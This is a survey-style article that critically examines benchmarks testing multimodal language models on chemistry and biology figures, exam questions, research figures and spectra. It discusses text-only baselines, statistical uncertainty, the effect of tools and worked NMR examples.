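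Even the recomputed gaps don't measure reading alone, because the expert notes can contain the answer. The printed biology example shows a diagram of the female reproductive system and asks which hormone is responsible for ovulation, what happens to part B if fertilisation does not occur, and what the corpus luteum does. The notes identify part B as the uterus, which is fair help with reading the diagram. But they also answer all three questions by stating that a surge of luteinising hormone triggers ovulation, that the lining of the uterus sheds without fertilisation, and that the corpus luteum secretes progesterone. A model that improves with these notes may have lacked knowledge of biology rather than the ability to read the diagram.

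Kukreja and colleagues also break down the results by type of figure, averaged over the open-source models. Answering from a description raised scores most for molecular structures (9.4 points) and reaction mechanisms (8.7). Among the biology figures, the gain was largest for phylogenetic trees (7.1), followed by cell diagrams (5.8), ecological diagrams (5.3) and anatomical drawings (4.2). They take this as evidence that drawings of molecules are the hardest figures to perceive and use.

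The 9.4-point gain for molecules doesn't show that they are hard to perceive, because the models' descriptions had to be good enough to help. Better evidence is that expert notes beat the models' own descriptions by 8.2 points for molecular structures, more than for any other figure type, although this difference also includes any chemistry the notes revealed. Kukreja and colleagues don't publish accuracy or text-only scores by figure type, so it isn't known from DISSECT how often models answer tree questions correctly, or how many of those questions need the tree.

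### Chemistry olympiad questions without their figures

*Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested 40 models on USNCO-V, a benchmark of 473 four-option questions with figures from the US National Chemistry Olympiad. Of these, 204 come from local exams and 269 from national ones. GPT-5 scored highest, at 93.2%, and the best open-source model, Intern-S1, scored 58.2%. On the 2025 national exam, GPT-5 scored 86.3% on the questions with figures, while students scored an estimated 44.6%. The student estimate is based on published cutoff scores, so it probably covers the whole exam rather than only the questions with figures.

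The study is best known for finding that models sometimes do better without the image. *AI vs. the Olympiad*, the researchers' account for a general audience, presents this as the most counter-intuitive result and suggests that irrelevant details in diagrams distract smaller models.

The evidence for this is thin. Cui and colleagues removed the images for only five of the 40 models, and the improvement they report is for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the local papers. Its score rose by 2.4 points without the images, or about five questions out of 204. With the images it had scored 30.9%, which is barely distinguishable from guessing, so removing them was unlikely to lower its score much.

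The stronger models needed the figures. Without them, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 51.9% on the local papers and from 87.7% to 46.4% on the national ones. Every question has four options, so correcting for guessing is more reliable here than in DISSECT. After that correction, o4-mini's accuracy without figures was 43% of its accuracy with them on the local papers and 34% on the national ones. Some chemistry questions evidently depend less on their figures than the DISSECT set suggests.

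Cui and colleagues also removed the question but kept the figure and the options, and o4-mini still scored about 60%. A structure and four candidate names are often enough to infer the question, so models can use shortcuts from the image as well as the text.

GPT-4.1 mini, a mid-range model, gained more from reasoning step by step than from seeing the figures. Under the standard instructions, which required a single letter with no explanation, it scored 48.3% on the local papers with the images and 9.3 points less without them. When Cui and colleagues let it reason step by step with the images, it scored 74.6%. The 9.3-point loss probably understates how much the figures can help, because a model that has to answer at once may not get much out of a figure that it could use if it reasoned first.

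USNCO-V also reports scores by type of image, and which types score highest varies by model. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at least 97% on tables, while GPT-5 scored between the high 80s and low 90s on molecular structures and apparatus. GPT-4.1 did better on molecular structures (about 64%) than on tables (49–55%), which would not be expected if molecular structures were simply harder to read. These differences are weak evidence of how well the models read each type of image, because the questions attached to each type also differ in difficulty and USNCO-V doesn't report text-only scores by type.

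### Replacing the drawing with SMILES

Replacing a structural formula with a SMILES string comes closer to testing whether the drawing itself is the obstacle than withholding the formula does, because the model still receives the molecule. *ChemVTS-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this with Chinese high-school chemistry questions. Chemistry teachers selected 445 questions whose figures were hard to put into words. Six models answered them as images, and some questions also came as text with SMILES strings or as text with separate pictures.

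Every model had a higher average with SMILES than with images, and Huang and colleagues conclude that visual input remains challenging. However, they could write only 95 of the 445 questions in SMILES, so the two averages cover different sets of questions. More than three quarters of the image questions concern what they call structural chemistry, which includes crystal lattices, the models' worst area. Judging by the reported percentages, only 39 of those 342 questions have a SMILES version.

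Organic chemistry allows a much fairer comparison, since 49 of its 50 questions exist in both forms. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | All questions: image (445) | All questions: SMILES (95) | Organic: image (50) | Organic: SMILES (49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3 | 81.1 | 66.0 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.7 | 85.3 | 84.0 | 79.6 |
| Doubao 1.6 Vision | 65.2 | 76.8 | 88.0 | 79.6 |
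| Qwen3-VL | 66.1 | 69.5 | 72.0 | 67.3 |
| InternVL 3 | 34.4 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.2 | 33.7 | 57.9 | 42.0 | 55.1 |

On the organic questions, only GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 scored higher with SMILES than with the drawing. InternVL 3 did about equally well with either, and the other three models scored somewhat higher with the drawing. Each question is worth two points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The results give no sign that models generally did worse when reading organic structures from a picture, at least at school level. A version of Doubao marked the answers, and this may have favoured Doubao, which was also one of the six models tested.

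GPT-5 was the least consistent of the closed models on the 95 questions that were given both as an image and in SMILES. It was either right both times or wrong both times on 69 of them, compared with 86 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the other 26, more than a quarter of the total, it was right in only one format. Replacing an image with SMILES also adds a different task, because the model has to work out rings and branches from a line of text, and it may do that badly even if it reads drawings well.

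### A tree question that did not need its tree

Dang and colleagues also tested the five closed models on their Vietnamese exam questions without the figures. Average accuracy fell from 72.7% to 51.5%, while random guessing would score 25.9%. After correction for guessing, the models kept about 55% of the accuracy they had with the figures. The best of them, Gemini 3 Pro, kept about 61%.

Models can answer a question correctly without its image even when the text seems to contain no clues. In one biology question, the task was to identify the two most closely related species in a phylogenetic tree. The species had numbers instead of names, so knowledge of real animals was no help. All five models chose the correct pair, 4 and 5, without the tree.

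The reason Gemini 3 Pro gave for its choice was that close relatives in exercises of this kind usually share the last fork and carry adjacent numbers. This is a sensible guess, because species that share a fork are drawn side by side and illustrators number the tips in order across the page. Claude Sonnet 4's response included the rule for reading a tree and picked the right pair, even though it also stated that the model couldn't see the tree. Numbering the tips at random would have prevented models from guessing the pair this way.

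All five models answered 497 of the 2,548 questions correctly without the figures, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. If they had guessed independently among four options, all five would have been right on only two or three questions. When Dang and colleagues removed the 497 questions, average accuracy with the figures fell by only 4 points, to 62.8%, and the models kept the same order. A benchmark can therefore rank models sensibly even if they can answer many of its questions without the figures.

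Dang and colleagues also found that when a model was wrong with the figure, it had given the same answer without it 42% of the time. They take this as a sign that models rely on their expectations and ignore the image. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because with three wrong options, up to a third of the errors could match by coincidence, and a model will tend to choose a tempting wrong option with or without the figure. Some of these errors probably do come from ignoring the figure, but it's impossible to tell how many from the 42%.

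### Changing part of the picture

A benchmark can pass the text-only test even if it doesn't require careful looking. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) showed this with everyday photographs and seven open-source models. One of its benchmarks, POPE, asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object, such as a baseball glove, appears in a photo. The models scored 94–98% with the photos and 50–57% without them. Guessing would score 50%, so POPE easily passes the text-only test.

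When Lan and colleagues blacked out three quarters of each photo, the models still scored 76–81%. When they covered only the object in photos that contained it, the models still said it was there in 67–94% of cases. The black patch kept the object's outline, which may have given it away. A larger black box is a better test, and it reduced the figure to 44–84%. Finally, they used an image generator to replace the object with something else. Six models still answered "yes" 27–63% of the time, although the correct answer was always "no".

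The models seem to have relied on the surroundings. For example, a baseball player on a field suggests a glove, whether or not one is visible. Six of the seven models also never chose "unknown", even when Lan and colleagues added it as an option and supplied no image at all.

These results may not carry over to scientific figures, or to the strongest closed models. In a drawing of a molecule, nothing around a wedge shows whether it should be solid or hashed. But most alanine in textbooks is L-alanine, so a model could name it correctly without looking at the wedge. A test equivalent to swapping the glove would change the hashed wedge to a solid one and check whether the answer changes to D-alanine. A model that relies on convention would still answer L-alanine.

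Cui and colleagues hid only part of each olympiad figure at a time, sliding a small black square across it and recording how much the model's confidence in its answer dropped at each position. Large drops show which parts of the figure the answer depends on, which a score can't show. In one stereochemistry question, a model that answered immediately relied mainly on a single methyl group and chose the wrong molecule. After step-by-step reasoning, it drew on several of the groups around the stereocentre and chose correctly, though this is a single illustrated case.

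Average scores can also hide changes in both directions. The 21-point drop in Dang and colleagues' experiment could mean that the figures turned 21% of the answers from wrong to right and harmed none, or that they corrected 30% and turned 9% from right to wrong. Researchers would have to publish the results for each question to show which happened.

A question may not test the intended skill even if a model can answer it only with the figure. Suppose the tips of a phylogenetic tree are numbered at random, so that no one can guess from the text which two are most closely related. A model could still pick the two labels nearest each other on the page. It would often be right, and it would fail without the tree, just like a model that had traced the branches.

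## Questions written by scientists about research figures

The figures in research papers are much less tidy than those in exams. Scientists draw them for colleagues, who can cope with a dozen panels, unexplained abbreviations and half-page captions. Several teams have built benchmarks from such figures or the data behind them, and most have had specialists write or check the questions.

Specialists can also prevent many of the shortcuts that let models answer exam questions without looking at the figure. A chemist can offer two products that a careless reader would confuse as answer options. A biologist can ask for a value that appears in a paper only as the height of a bar. Such questions take a long time to write and check, so these benchmarks are small. LABBench2, a set of biology research tasks, has only 101 questions about figures.

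### Naming things and working things out

MaCBench, created by the research groups LamaLab and M3RG, covers chemistry and materials science. Its 34 tasks fall into three areas of scientific work: extracting data from the literature, understanding experiments and interpreting results. They range from recognizing laboratory equipment to reading spectra, and most questions are multiple choice. *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, reports that leading models were nearly perfect at identifying equipment and extracting data in standard formats. They were much weaker at spatial reasoning, combining information from images and text, and multi-step inference.

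A model shown a photograph of a distillation might correctly name the flask, the condenser and the thermometer but miss that the cooling water is connected the wrong way round. Each object has a characteristic look, but spotting the fault requires checking which hose leads to which end of the condenser.

The current leaderboard, LamaLab × M3RG's *MaCBench*, tracks each family of models over time and groups tasks by whether they need perception or reasoning, and by how many steps they take. Scores fall as the number of steps rises. Some decline is inevitable because each step adds a chance of error. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, its accuracy on a task with n steps is 0.9ⁿ, or 59% for five steps. At 98% per step, its accuracy on five steps would be 90%. Low scores on long tasks therefore don't establish a separate weakness in reasoning, since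 occasional mistakes in reading each part of the figure would have the same effect. The long and short tasks also differ in subject and type of figure.

*Scientists' First Exam* (2025), by the PrismaX Team at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, comes closer to comparing levels of difficulty on the same kind of figure. Its 830 questions cover astronomy, chemistry, earth science, life science and materials science, at three levels that the team calls perception, understanding and comparative reasoning. Mass spectra appear at all three. A model has to count the peaks of certain fragments at the perception level, infer which elements the compound contains at the understanding level, and pick the molecular structure that best fits the spectrum at the reasoning level.

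Between two and five experts in each science helped define the 66 tasks and chose the data for them. The team then made images from research database files, such as protein structures and RNA sequences, and the experts wrote questions and answers about them. Other experts checked each item. Because the figures were drawn for the test, they don't have the captions and crowded layout of published figures. A question has 2.3 images on average and can have as many as 18.

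OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 16 models tested in 2025, at 34.1%, while the open-source InternVL3 scored 26.5%. GPT-4o marked the answers. About a third of the questions are multiple choice. If each has four options, a model that guessed on them and got everything else wrong would score about 9%.

A low score on this test doesn't necessarily mean that a model reads figures poorly, because some of the answers aren't in the figures. In one chemistry task, the model is shown a molecule and must estimate how much of it binds to proteins in blood plasma, which affects how a drug behaves in the body. A chemist can't read that number off a structural formula, and would measure it or predict it from data on similar compounds. The team also capped each response at 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). If the cap included the hidden reasoning that o3 writes before it answers, that reasoning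 may have been cut off on the harder questions.

With 830 questions spread over 66 tasks, a typical task has about 13. For a score s on n questions, the standard error, which is roughly how far the score would typically move with a fresh sample of similar questions, is

√(s(1 − s)/n).

A score of 34% on 13 questions has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The whole test can distinguish o3 from InternVL3, but it can't establish, for example, that a model is better at counting fragment peaks than at classifying galaxies.

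### Reaction schemes alone and in their papers

A reaction scheme is a figure with arrows leading from drawings of the starting materials to drawings of the products. Chemists write the reagents, temperature, time and yield around the arrows. They often use the letter R for a part of the molecule that varies, and list the options for R below the scheme. A reader has to combine the structural formulas, arrows and text to work out what each substance does in the reaction.

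*RxnBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses 305 such schemes from recent open-access papers in eight chemistry and general science journals. Each scheme has five four-option questions, for a total of 1,525. OpenAI's o4-mini proposed the questions and answers, and doctoral students in organic chemistry checked, changed or completely rewrote them. The model then proposed three wrong options for each question, which the students also edited.

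The students' expertise mattered most when they edited the wrong options. They removed chemically impossible molecules, which a model could reject without seeing the scheme, and made the options similar in length and format. They also added molecules that closely resemble the correct product, such as its mirror image or a molecule with the same group attached at a different position. A model has to look at the wedged bonds to tell two mirror images apart.

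Few of the questions are this demanding, though. The largest category, with 568 questions (37%), is fact extraction. It includes "What is the title of this chemical reaction scheme?", which a model can answer by reading printed words. Another 252 are about the roles of reagents, such as "Which molecule acts as the oxidant in this transformation?" To answer that, the model has to find the labels around the arrow and know which substance takes electrons from another. Of the rest, 296 are about mechanisms, 216 about comparisons, 59 about the scheme as a whole and 134 (9%) about recognizing structures.

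A model can get a high overall score without being able to read molecules at all. If it guessed on the 134 structure questions and answered all the others correctly, it would score 93%. Li and colleagues found that models were good at extracting explicit text but struggled with precise structures and chemical logic. Models that reason before answering did significantly better than those that don't.

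Starting from a model's drafts may also have shaped the test. The students could discard any draft, but people who edit a list of suggestions often keep its general outline. The more of o4-mini's ideas they kept, the more the questions concern what a 2025 model could detect in a scheme rather than details it missed.

For the other half of RxnBench, the students wrote five questions on each of 108 complete papers, without the same drafting procedure. The paper's text might discuss "compound 3a", for example, and the model has to find its structure in a scheme on another page. Some answer options are drawings, and the wrong ones show real, valid molecules that differ from the correct one in chain length, the position of a group or the direction of a wedge. The model has to compare one drawing with another and can't rely on a chemical name or formula in the options.

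None of the models reached 50% on the full papers, which is a better result than it sounds because any number of the four options can be correct, from none to all. That gives 16 possible combinations. If only the exact combination counts, random guessing would score about 6%, and a model that judged each option correctly 84% of the time, independently of the others, would score just under 50% (0.84⁴).

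The format also makes it impossible to tell how much the surrounding paper adds to the difficulty, because the single schemes and the full papers have different questions. Each single-scheme question has one correct answer out of four. A lower score on the full papers could come from the length of the paper, the harder questions or the stricter answer format.

### Marking the steps

When a chemistry problem has several parts, a wrong final answer can come from a drawing that the model misread earlier. Suppose part (a) asks for the structure of a product and part (b) asks what that product turns into when heated. A model that misreads one wedge in part (a) may carry the error into part (b), even if it applies the right reaction. A test that marks only the final answer gives no credit for the correct chemistry and doesn't show where the error began.

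*ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of competition-level chemistry problems, based partly on research papers and partly on chemistry competitions and textbooks. The team chose which problems to keep through expert review and trials with models and students. Answers are marked point by point, as a human examiner would mark them. A program checks formal answers, such as structures, for chemical equivalence, and a separate AI judge marks more flexible answers.

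Guo and colleagues gave models the same problems under three sets of conditions. The table shows the percentage of marks GPT-5.6 Sol earned under each.

| How the model works through a problem | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| It answers all the parts at once | 23.2 |
| It answers one part at a time and sees its own earlier answers | 28.8 |
| It answers each part separately and receives the correct result of the part before | 30.4 |

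GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.6 points higher when it answered the parts of a question one at a time instead of all at once. Replacing its previous answer with the correct one added only another 1.6 points, and the model still lost about 70% of the marks. Errors carried over from earlier parts apparently explain little of the failure.

Each gap between two scores can have more than one cause, although Guo and colleagues argue that it isolates a single one. A model that answers one part at a time can also put more effort into each part. In the last condition, the model is given the correct result of the preceding part but no longer sees the answers it gave to all the others. If it needs a structure from part (a) to answer part (d), losing that answer puts it at a disadvantage, which may be why the gain was so small. The scores are also low partly because the team used difficulty as one criterion for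 keeping problems.

ChemArgus pairs every image with a written description of what a competent reader would extract from it, which is its most useful feature for questions about figures. The team can give a model either the image or the description and leave the rest of the problem unchanged. As with the expert notes in Kukreja and colleagues' DISSECT, comparing the results measures how well the model reads the figure only if the description is limited to what the figure shows, here atoms, bonds, wedges and labels.

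The written descriptions of figures are also less new than Guo and colleagues suggest. They write that no earlier multimodal chemistry benchmark supplied a controlled description of every figure, but their own comparison table lists MaCBench and SUPERChem as doing so. The combination of these descriptions with partial marks and different ways of working through a problem does appear to be new.

### The same question with the figure, the paper or neither

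LABBench2 isolates the difficulty of finding a figure better than RxnBench does, because its questions stay the same. The benchmark, made by the company Edison Scientific, contains about 1,900 biology research tasks. Its predecessor, LAB-Bench, had 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories, according to its maker, FutureHouse. One category, FigQA, tested models on figures supplied as images.

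Biologists usually have to find the right paper before they can read its figures. *LABBench2* (Laurent, 2026), which announces the new benchmark, describes reliable retrieval as a key need for research and explains that the redesigned figure and table questions include it. The figure section, FigQA2, has 101 newly written questions with no answer options. Models answer each question in three ways: with the figure as an image, with the whole paper as a PDF, and with only the question, so they have to find the paper themselves.

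Contracted specialists who have a PhD in biology or a related field, or are working towards one, wrote the questions for *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026). They were told to write questions that could be answered only from the figure, not from the paper's text or any other source. Over several rounds, reviewers checked that each question met this requirement, that its answer was correct and that it contained enough information to identify the paper. A suitable question might name a protein and a type of cell and ask at which dose two curves cross, as long as the paper's text doesn't give the dose.

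The table gives the best score, in percent, that Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* leaderboard lists for each version. GPT-5.2 has the top figure score in all three versions. The best scores on a matching set of 100 questions about tables belong to three different models.

| What the model receives | Figures | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| The figure or table as an image | 66.3 | 95.0 |
| The whole paper | 64.4 | 88.0 |
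| Only the question | 42.6 | 70.0 |

GPT-5.2 answered 67 of the figure questions correctly when given the image, 65 when given the paper and 43 when given neither. The two-question difference between the image and the paper could easily be due to chance, although Laurent and colleagues write that performance falls at each stage. Having to find the right panel in the paper made little difference, at least for this model. The 22-question drop without the paper is much harder to explain by chance.

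Edison Scientific ran each of the five models with and without tools such as web search. GPT-5.2's 42.6%, its best result without a supplied figure, probably came from a run in which it could look for the paper online, so it would have seen the figure for some of the questions. That score shouldn't be treated as equivalent to the text-only scores in DISSECT. The equivalent is the result with no figure and no tools, which would also test whether the specialists succeeded in writing questions that can't be answered from general knowledge.

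The difference between figures and tables is too large for the paper's length to explain. With the image supplied, the best model correctly answered 95% of the table questions but 66% of the figure questions. Tables contain their values as printed text, whereas a reader of a graph has to match a colour to the legend, follow a curve and estimate a height against an axis. The two sets contain different questions, so the 29-point difference doesn't measure graph reading alone. But it agrees with the exam results, in which models did very well on chemistry questions with tables, and it is a good reason to score tables and figures separately.

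Laurent and colleagues are generous when they call it impressive how well models now understand the figures they are given, since the best model on their leaderboard got a third of the figure questions wrong. The newest model on the leaderboard is Claude Opus 4.6, though, and models released later in 2026 may do considerably better.

### What tools add

Some wrong answers occur because details are too small for the model to make out or because it estimates values instead of measuring them. A model that can write and run code can crop and enlarge one panel and find the pixel where a bar ends. It can then use the axis marks to convert that position into a value.

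Anthropic measured the effect on the older, multiple-choice FigQA and on CharXiv, a set of questions about 2,323 charts from scientific papers. *Section 6*, an online summary of the capability tests for the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, gives the results. The models could crop the images and use the Python programming language with image-processing software. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the last column gives the share of errors that disappeared.

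| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.5 | 75.1 | 40 |
| FigQA | Claude Mythos Preview | 79.7 | 89.0 | 46 |
| CharXiv | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.5 | 78.9 | 45 |
| CharXiv | Claude Mythos Preview | 86.1 | 93.2 | 51 |

Tools removed between two fifths and half of the errors in each case. Many of these were probably reading errors, because cropping an image adds no knowledge of biology. Some may have been arithmetic mistakes, which code also prevents, and on FigQA a few may have been corrected by lucky guesses. The models will also have misread some figures even with tools. The share of errors removed is therefore only a rough guide to the share that were reading errors.

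Expert humans scored 77.0% on FigQA. Claude Mythos Preview beat them without tools, and Opus 4.6 came within two points of them with tools but was almost 19 points behind without tools. So whether a model reads biology figures as well as an expert can depend on whether the testers let it enlarge the picture. A fair comparison would also depend on what the experts were allowed to do, since a person can zoom in on a screen or hold a ruler against it.

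The available scores suggest that GPT-5.2 gains about ten points on FigQA2 when it can use tools. Inspect Evals' *LABBench2*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tests hosted by the UK government, gives the model's published score with the image and without tools as 56.4%, or 57 correct answers. The 66.3% on Edison Scientific's leaderboard therefore presumably comes from the run with tools. But the company's runs with tools also used a high setting for reasoning effort, which makes a model think for longer before it answers, so some of the ten extra correct answers may be due to that setting.

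Tools don't always help. Edison Scientific also gave models whole papers and asked questions about the tables in them, with the results listed in *TableQA2 (pdf)*. With tools and high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 81% to 88%, Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 88%, and GPT-5.2 Pro fell from 82% to 80%. Tables contain little to measure, and enlarging the print doesn't help a model that can already read it.

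Web search helps a model find a paper. Laurent and colleagues saw large gains from tools on questions about the text of papers, patents and clinical trials, but much smaller gains on questions about figures when models had to find the paper themselves. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 85% on questions that require finding a paper and reading its text, twice the best score on figures under the same conditions. Models can evidently find many papers, so much of the remaining difficulty must come after the search, in obtaining the figure or reading it. For instance, a search tool may return a paper's text without its images, in which case a model would fail however well it reads figures.

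### What expert questions cost

The clearest drawback of questions written by scientists is that there are few of them. At a score of 66% on 101 questions, the standard error is 4.7 points, and halving it would take about 400 questions. The three versions of FigQA2 don't reduce this error, because they reuse the same 101 questions. Two models tested on separate sets of this size would have to differ by about 13 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The required difference is usually smaller when both models answer the same questions, but it is still too large to detect modest progress from one model to the next.

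A small question set shows even less about how well models read particular kinds of figures. Biology papers contain bar charts, survival curves, gels, heat maps, phylogenetic trees and other types. If FigQA2's 101 questions were split evenly among ten types, each type would have about ten questions, and one lucky guess would raise the score for that type by about ten points. FigQA2 is therefore too small to show whether models read phylogenetic trees worse than bar charts.

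Researchers can make far larger tests by generating questions from existing labels. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) produced Bio-VQA's 1.86 million questions this way from 217,000 images of organisms. The best of 18 open-weight models counted groups of two to ten animals exactly in only 41.7% of images. MicroVQA instead uses questions written by biologists about microscope images. Reading photographs and micrographs means recognizing textures and shapes that don't follow drawing conventions, so results on them don't carry over to diagrams.

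Generated questions can only cover what someone has already labelled, such as the species in a photograph. Databases don't record which of two curves in a published figure rises first, or why the researchers ran an extra control, so a person has to look at the figure and write those questions.

Experts also have to agree on the answer, which is harder for research figures than for exam questions because a value read from a graph is an estimate. If a bar ends a little below 0.45, one careful biologist may write 0.44 and another 0.43, and whoever marks the answers has to decide how much difference to accept. FigQA2 uses open answers and leaves that decision to an AI judge. RxnBench avoids the problem by using multiple-choice questions, but models can then guess the right answer.

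Human experts disagreed with FigQA's answer key on 23% of the questions, even though the questions were multiple choice. They may have been careless, or worked outside their own specialty, or been right when the key was wrong, and the score alone can't distinguish these explanations. The Vietnamese exam benchmark also had wrong keys, but thousands of students might notice a bad key in a public exam, whereas only a few reviewers may have seen a question written for a benchmark.

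Repeating a test doesn't always give the same score. In a June 2026 rerun listed by Inspect Evals, GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on the FigQA2 images without tools, compared with the published 56.4%, a difference of four questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the rerun. The questions were the same, so the difference must come from something else, such as randomness in GPT-5.2's answers, small differences in the set-up or stricter grading of borderline values. The four-question difference is twice the gap between GPT-5.2's best scores with the image and with the whole paper.

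Running each model several times would reduce the effect of randomness, and with only 101 questions the extra runs would take little compute. The PrismaX Team ran each experiment on *Scientists' First Exam* once unless it stated otherwise, while Anthropic's standard procedure averages five runs. Averaging makes a model's score on a fixed set of questions steadier, but it can't make up for having few questions, because a model that happens to know the subject of ten of the papers will benefit in every run.

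Published figures may also be in a model's training data, and so may the questions once a benchmark is public. Anthropic found most of the CharXiv questions and their answers in its training data. It tested models on private, altered versions of the questions, and Claude Mythos Preview scored slightly higher on these (85.1%) than on the originals (83.2%), so memorized answers don't seem to have raised its score much. Anthropic couldn't make equally difficult variants for MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the MMMU exam benchmark, and left out the MMMU-Pro results because many of the images were in the training data.

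Replacing leaked questions is fairly cheap when a program writes them. Replacing FigQA2's questions would mean paying biologists to find new papers, write another hundred questions and put them through several rounds of review.

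## Tests built from spectra of known molecules

Chemists have recorded the spectra of known compounds for decades, and public databases now pair hundreds of thousands of spectra with the structures that produced them. To make a test question, a team can hide the structure in one of these pairs and ask for it. The answer key takes almost no work to produce, unlike the key to FigQA2, which experts wrote. Marking is also easy, because a program can compare the model's SMILES with the correct one. MaCBench and Scientists' First Exam include a few spectra among other figures, but several benchmarks consist almost entirely of spectra.

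A question can still be unfair even when the molecule is known. L-alanine and D-alanine have identical proton NMR, infrared and mass spectra, because the standard versions of these methods can't distinguish mirror images. *SpectraLLM* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a training example in which a language model must produce the SMILES string for one mirror form from a mass spectrum, although it could only guess which form was correct.

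### One formula and two esters

Suppose a chemist has a compound with the formula C₄H₈O₂. A molecule with n carbons, no rings and no double bonds has 2n + 2 hydrogens, like hexane with its six carbons and fourteen hydrogens. Each ring or double bond removes two hydrogens. Oxygen doesn't affect the count, because it forms two bonds and can sit between two other atoms without displacing anything. The number of rings and double bonds, called the degree of unsaturation, is therefore

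(2 × 4 + 2 − 8)/2 = 1.

A strong infrared band near 1740 cm⁻¹ would show that the compound has a carbon–oxygen double bond and so no ring. That still leaves several possible molecules, including ethyl acetate, CH₃–CO–O–CH₂–CH₃, and methyl propanoate, CH₃–CH₂–CO–O–CH₃. Both are esters, meaning that a carbon has a double bond to one oxygen and a single bond to another oxygen, which is also bonded to a second carbon.

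Their proton NMR spectra are confusingly similar. In both molecules, one CH₃ group is next to a CH₂ group, so by the n+1 rule the CH₃ signal splits into three peaks (a triplet) and the CH₂ signal into four (a quartet). The other CH₃ group has no hydrogens on an adjacent carbon, so its signal is a single peak (a singlet). The approximate positions, in ppm, are as follows.

| | Triplet, 3 hydrogens | Quartet, 2 hydrogens | Singlet, 3 hydrogens |
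|---|---|---|---|
| Ethyl acetate | 1.3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Methyl propanoate | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.7 |

Ethyl acetate and methyl propanoate give the same number of signals, with the same areas and splitting patterns, so a reader can tell them apart only by the signals' positions. Oxygen draws electrons away from nearby hydrogens, which moves their signal to the left, towards higher ppm. A quartet at 4.1 ppm comes from a CH₂ group attached to the oxygen, so the compound is ethyl acetate. If the quartet is at 2.3 ppm, the CH₂ group is next to the carbon–oxygen double bond, and the compound is methyl propanoate. Approximate positions are enough, because the order of the signals from left to right also differs. It is quartet, singlet, triplet for ethyl acetate and singlet, quartet, triplet for methyl propanoate.

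Solving this problem takes three abilities. The chemist first reads the plot and finds a quartet at 4.1 ppm. The next step is assignment, in which the chemist infers that this signal belongs to a CH₂ group between an oxygen and a CH₃ group. The chemist then assembles the molecule. Taking OCH₂CH₃ and the other CH₃ away from C₄H₈O₂ leaves one carbon and one oxygen, which must link the two pieces. A mistake at any step can produce the wrong ester.

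### SpectrumBench: fourteen tasks on pictures of spectra

MolPuzzle, released in 2024, was the first benchmark designed to test language models on spectra, according to *SpectrumWorld* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2025). Its makers used templates to generate questions that test whether models can recognize functional groups (recurring groups of atoms, such as OH) and work out structures from infrared, NMR and mass spectra. Yang and colleagues considered the questions too simple and the range of spectra too narrow. They reused MolPuzzle's data in their own benchmark, SpectrumBench, along with unpublished laboratory measurements, other public collections and spectra from journal articles.

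SpectrumBench has 572 questions in 14 tasks. A language model drafted the more routine questions and experts wrote the harder ones. There are 503 multiple-choice questions with four options each. For the other 69, the model being tested has to produce a molecule, a spectrum or a description, and GPT-4o marks the answer from 0 to 1. Models generally receive the spectra as images.

Yang and colleagues tested 23 models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average, at 67.8%. The table gives scores in percent for eight of the tasks.

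| Task | Questions | Average of 23 models | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the type of spectrum | 55 | 89.1 | 96.4 |
| Judging signal quality | 60 | 30.7 | 35.0 |
| Extracting basic features, such as peak positions | 51 | 70.2 | 90.2 |
| Recognizing functional groups | 45 | 56.1 | 75.6 |
| Assigning a peak to part of the molecule | 38 | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| Choosing the molecular structure | 80 | 56.1 | 68.8 |
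| "Forward problems" | 30 | 20.3 | 50.0 |
| "Inverse problems" | 20 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better at extracting features than at assigning peaks, which suggests that its main weakness was chemistry rather than reading the spectra. The size of the gap is only roughly known, because the standard error for a score of 65.8% on 38 questions is nearly 8 points.

Some of the questions can also be answered without the spectrum. In the printed example of choosing a structure, a model sees the mass spectrum of a compound with the formula C₁₁H₁₆ and picks one of four SMILES strings. Only one of the strings has 11 carbons, so the model can find the answer by counting carbons. Another example uses a Raman spectrum, which is related to the infrared spectrum but uses scattered light. The question states that there are strong peaks between 2800 and 3000 cm⁻¹ and asks which bond vibration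 causes them, so the model doesn't need to read the plot. Yang and colleagues report no text-only scores, so it isn't clear how common such questions are.

Other examples do depend on the picture. In one, the model has to choose which element a pair of mass peaks two units apart suggests, and the options include both chlorine and bromine. Both elements produce such a pair, but the peak heights have a ratio of about 3 to 1 for chlorine and are nearly equal for bromine, so the model has to compare the heights.

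Another question also gives the formula C₄H₈O₂, but with an infrared spectrum that has no strong band near 1700 cm⁻¹. The correct answer is an ether, in which an oxygen joins two carbons by single bonds. Dioxane, a ring of four carbons and two oxygens, would fit. A model answered "carboxylic acid", which fits the formula but would produce a strong band near 1700 cm⁻¹. The model may have misread the plot, or it may have relied on the formula, since many familiar C₄H₈O₂ compounds contain a carbon–oxygen double bond.

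The very low scores on signal quality may be due more to the answer options than to models failing to detect noise. When the question is whether a spectrum has obvious quality problems, and the options include both "Yes" and "Localized noise", a model can detect the noise and still choose the wrong option. Yang and colleagues conclude instead that models overlook small patches of noise.

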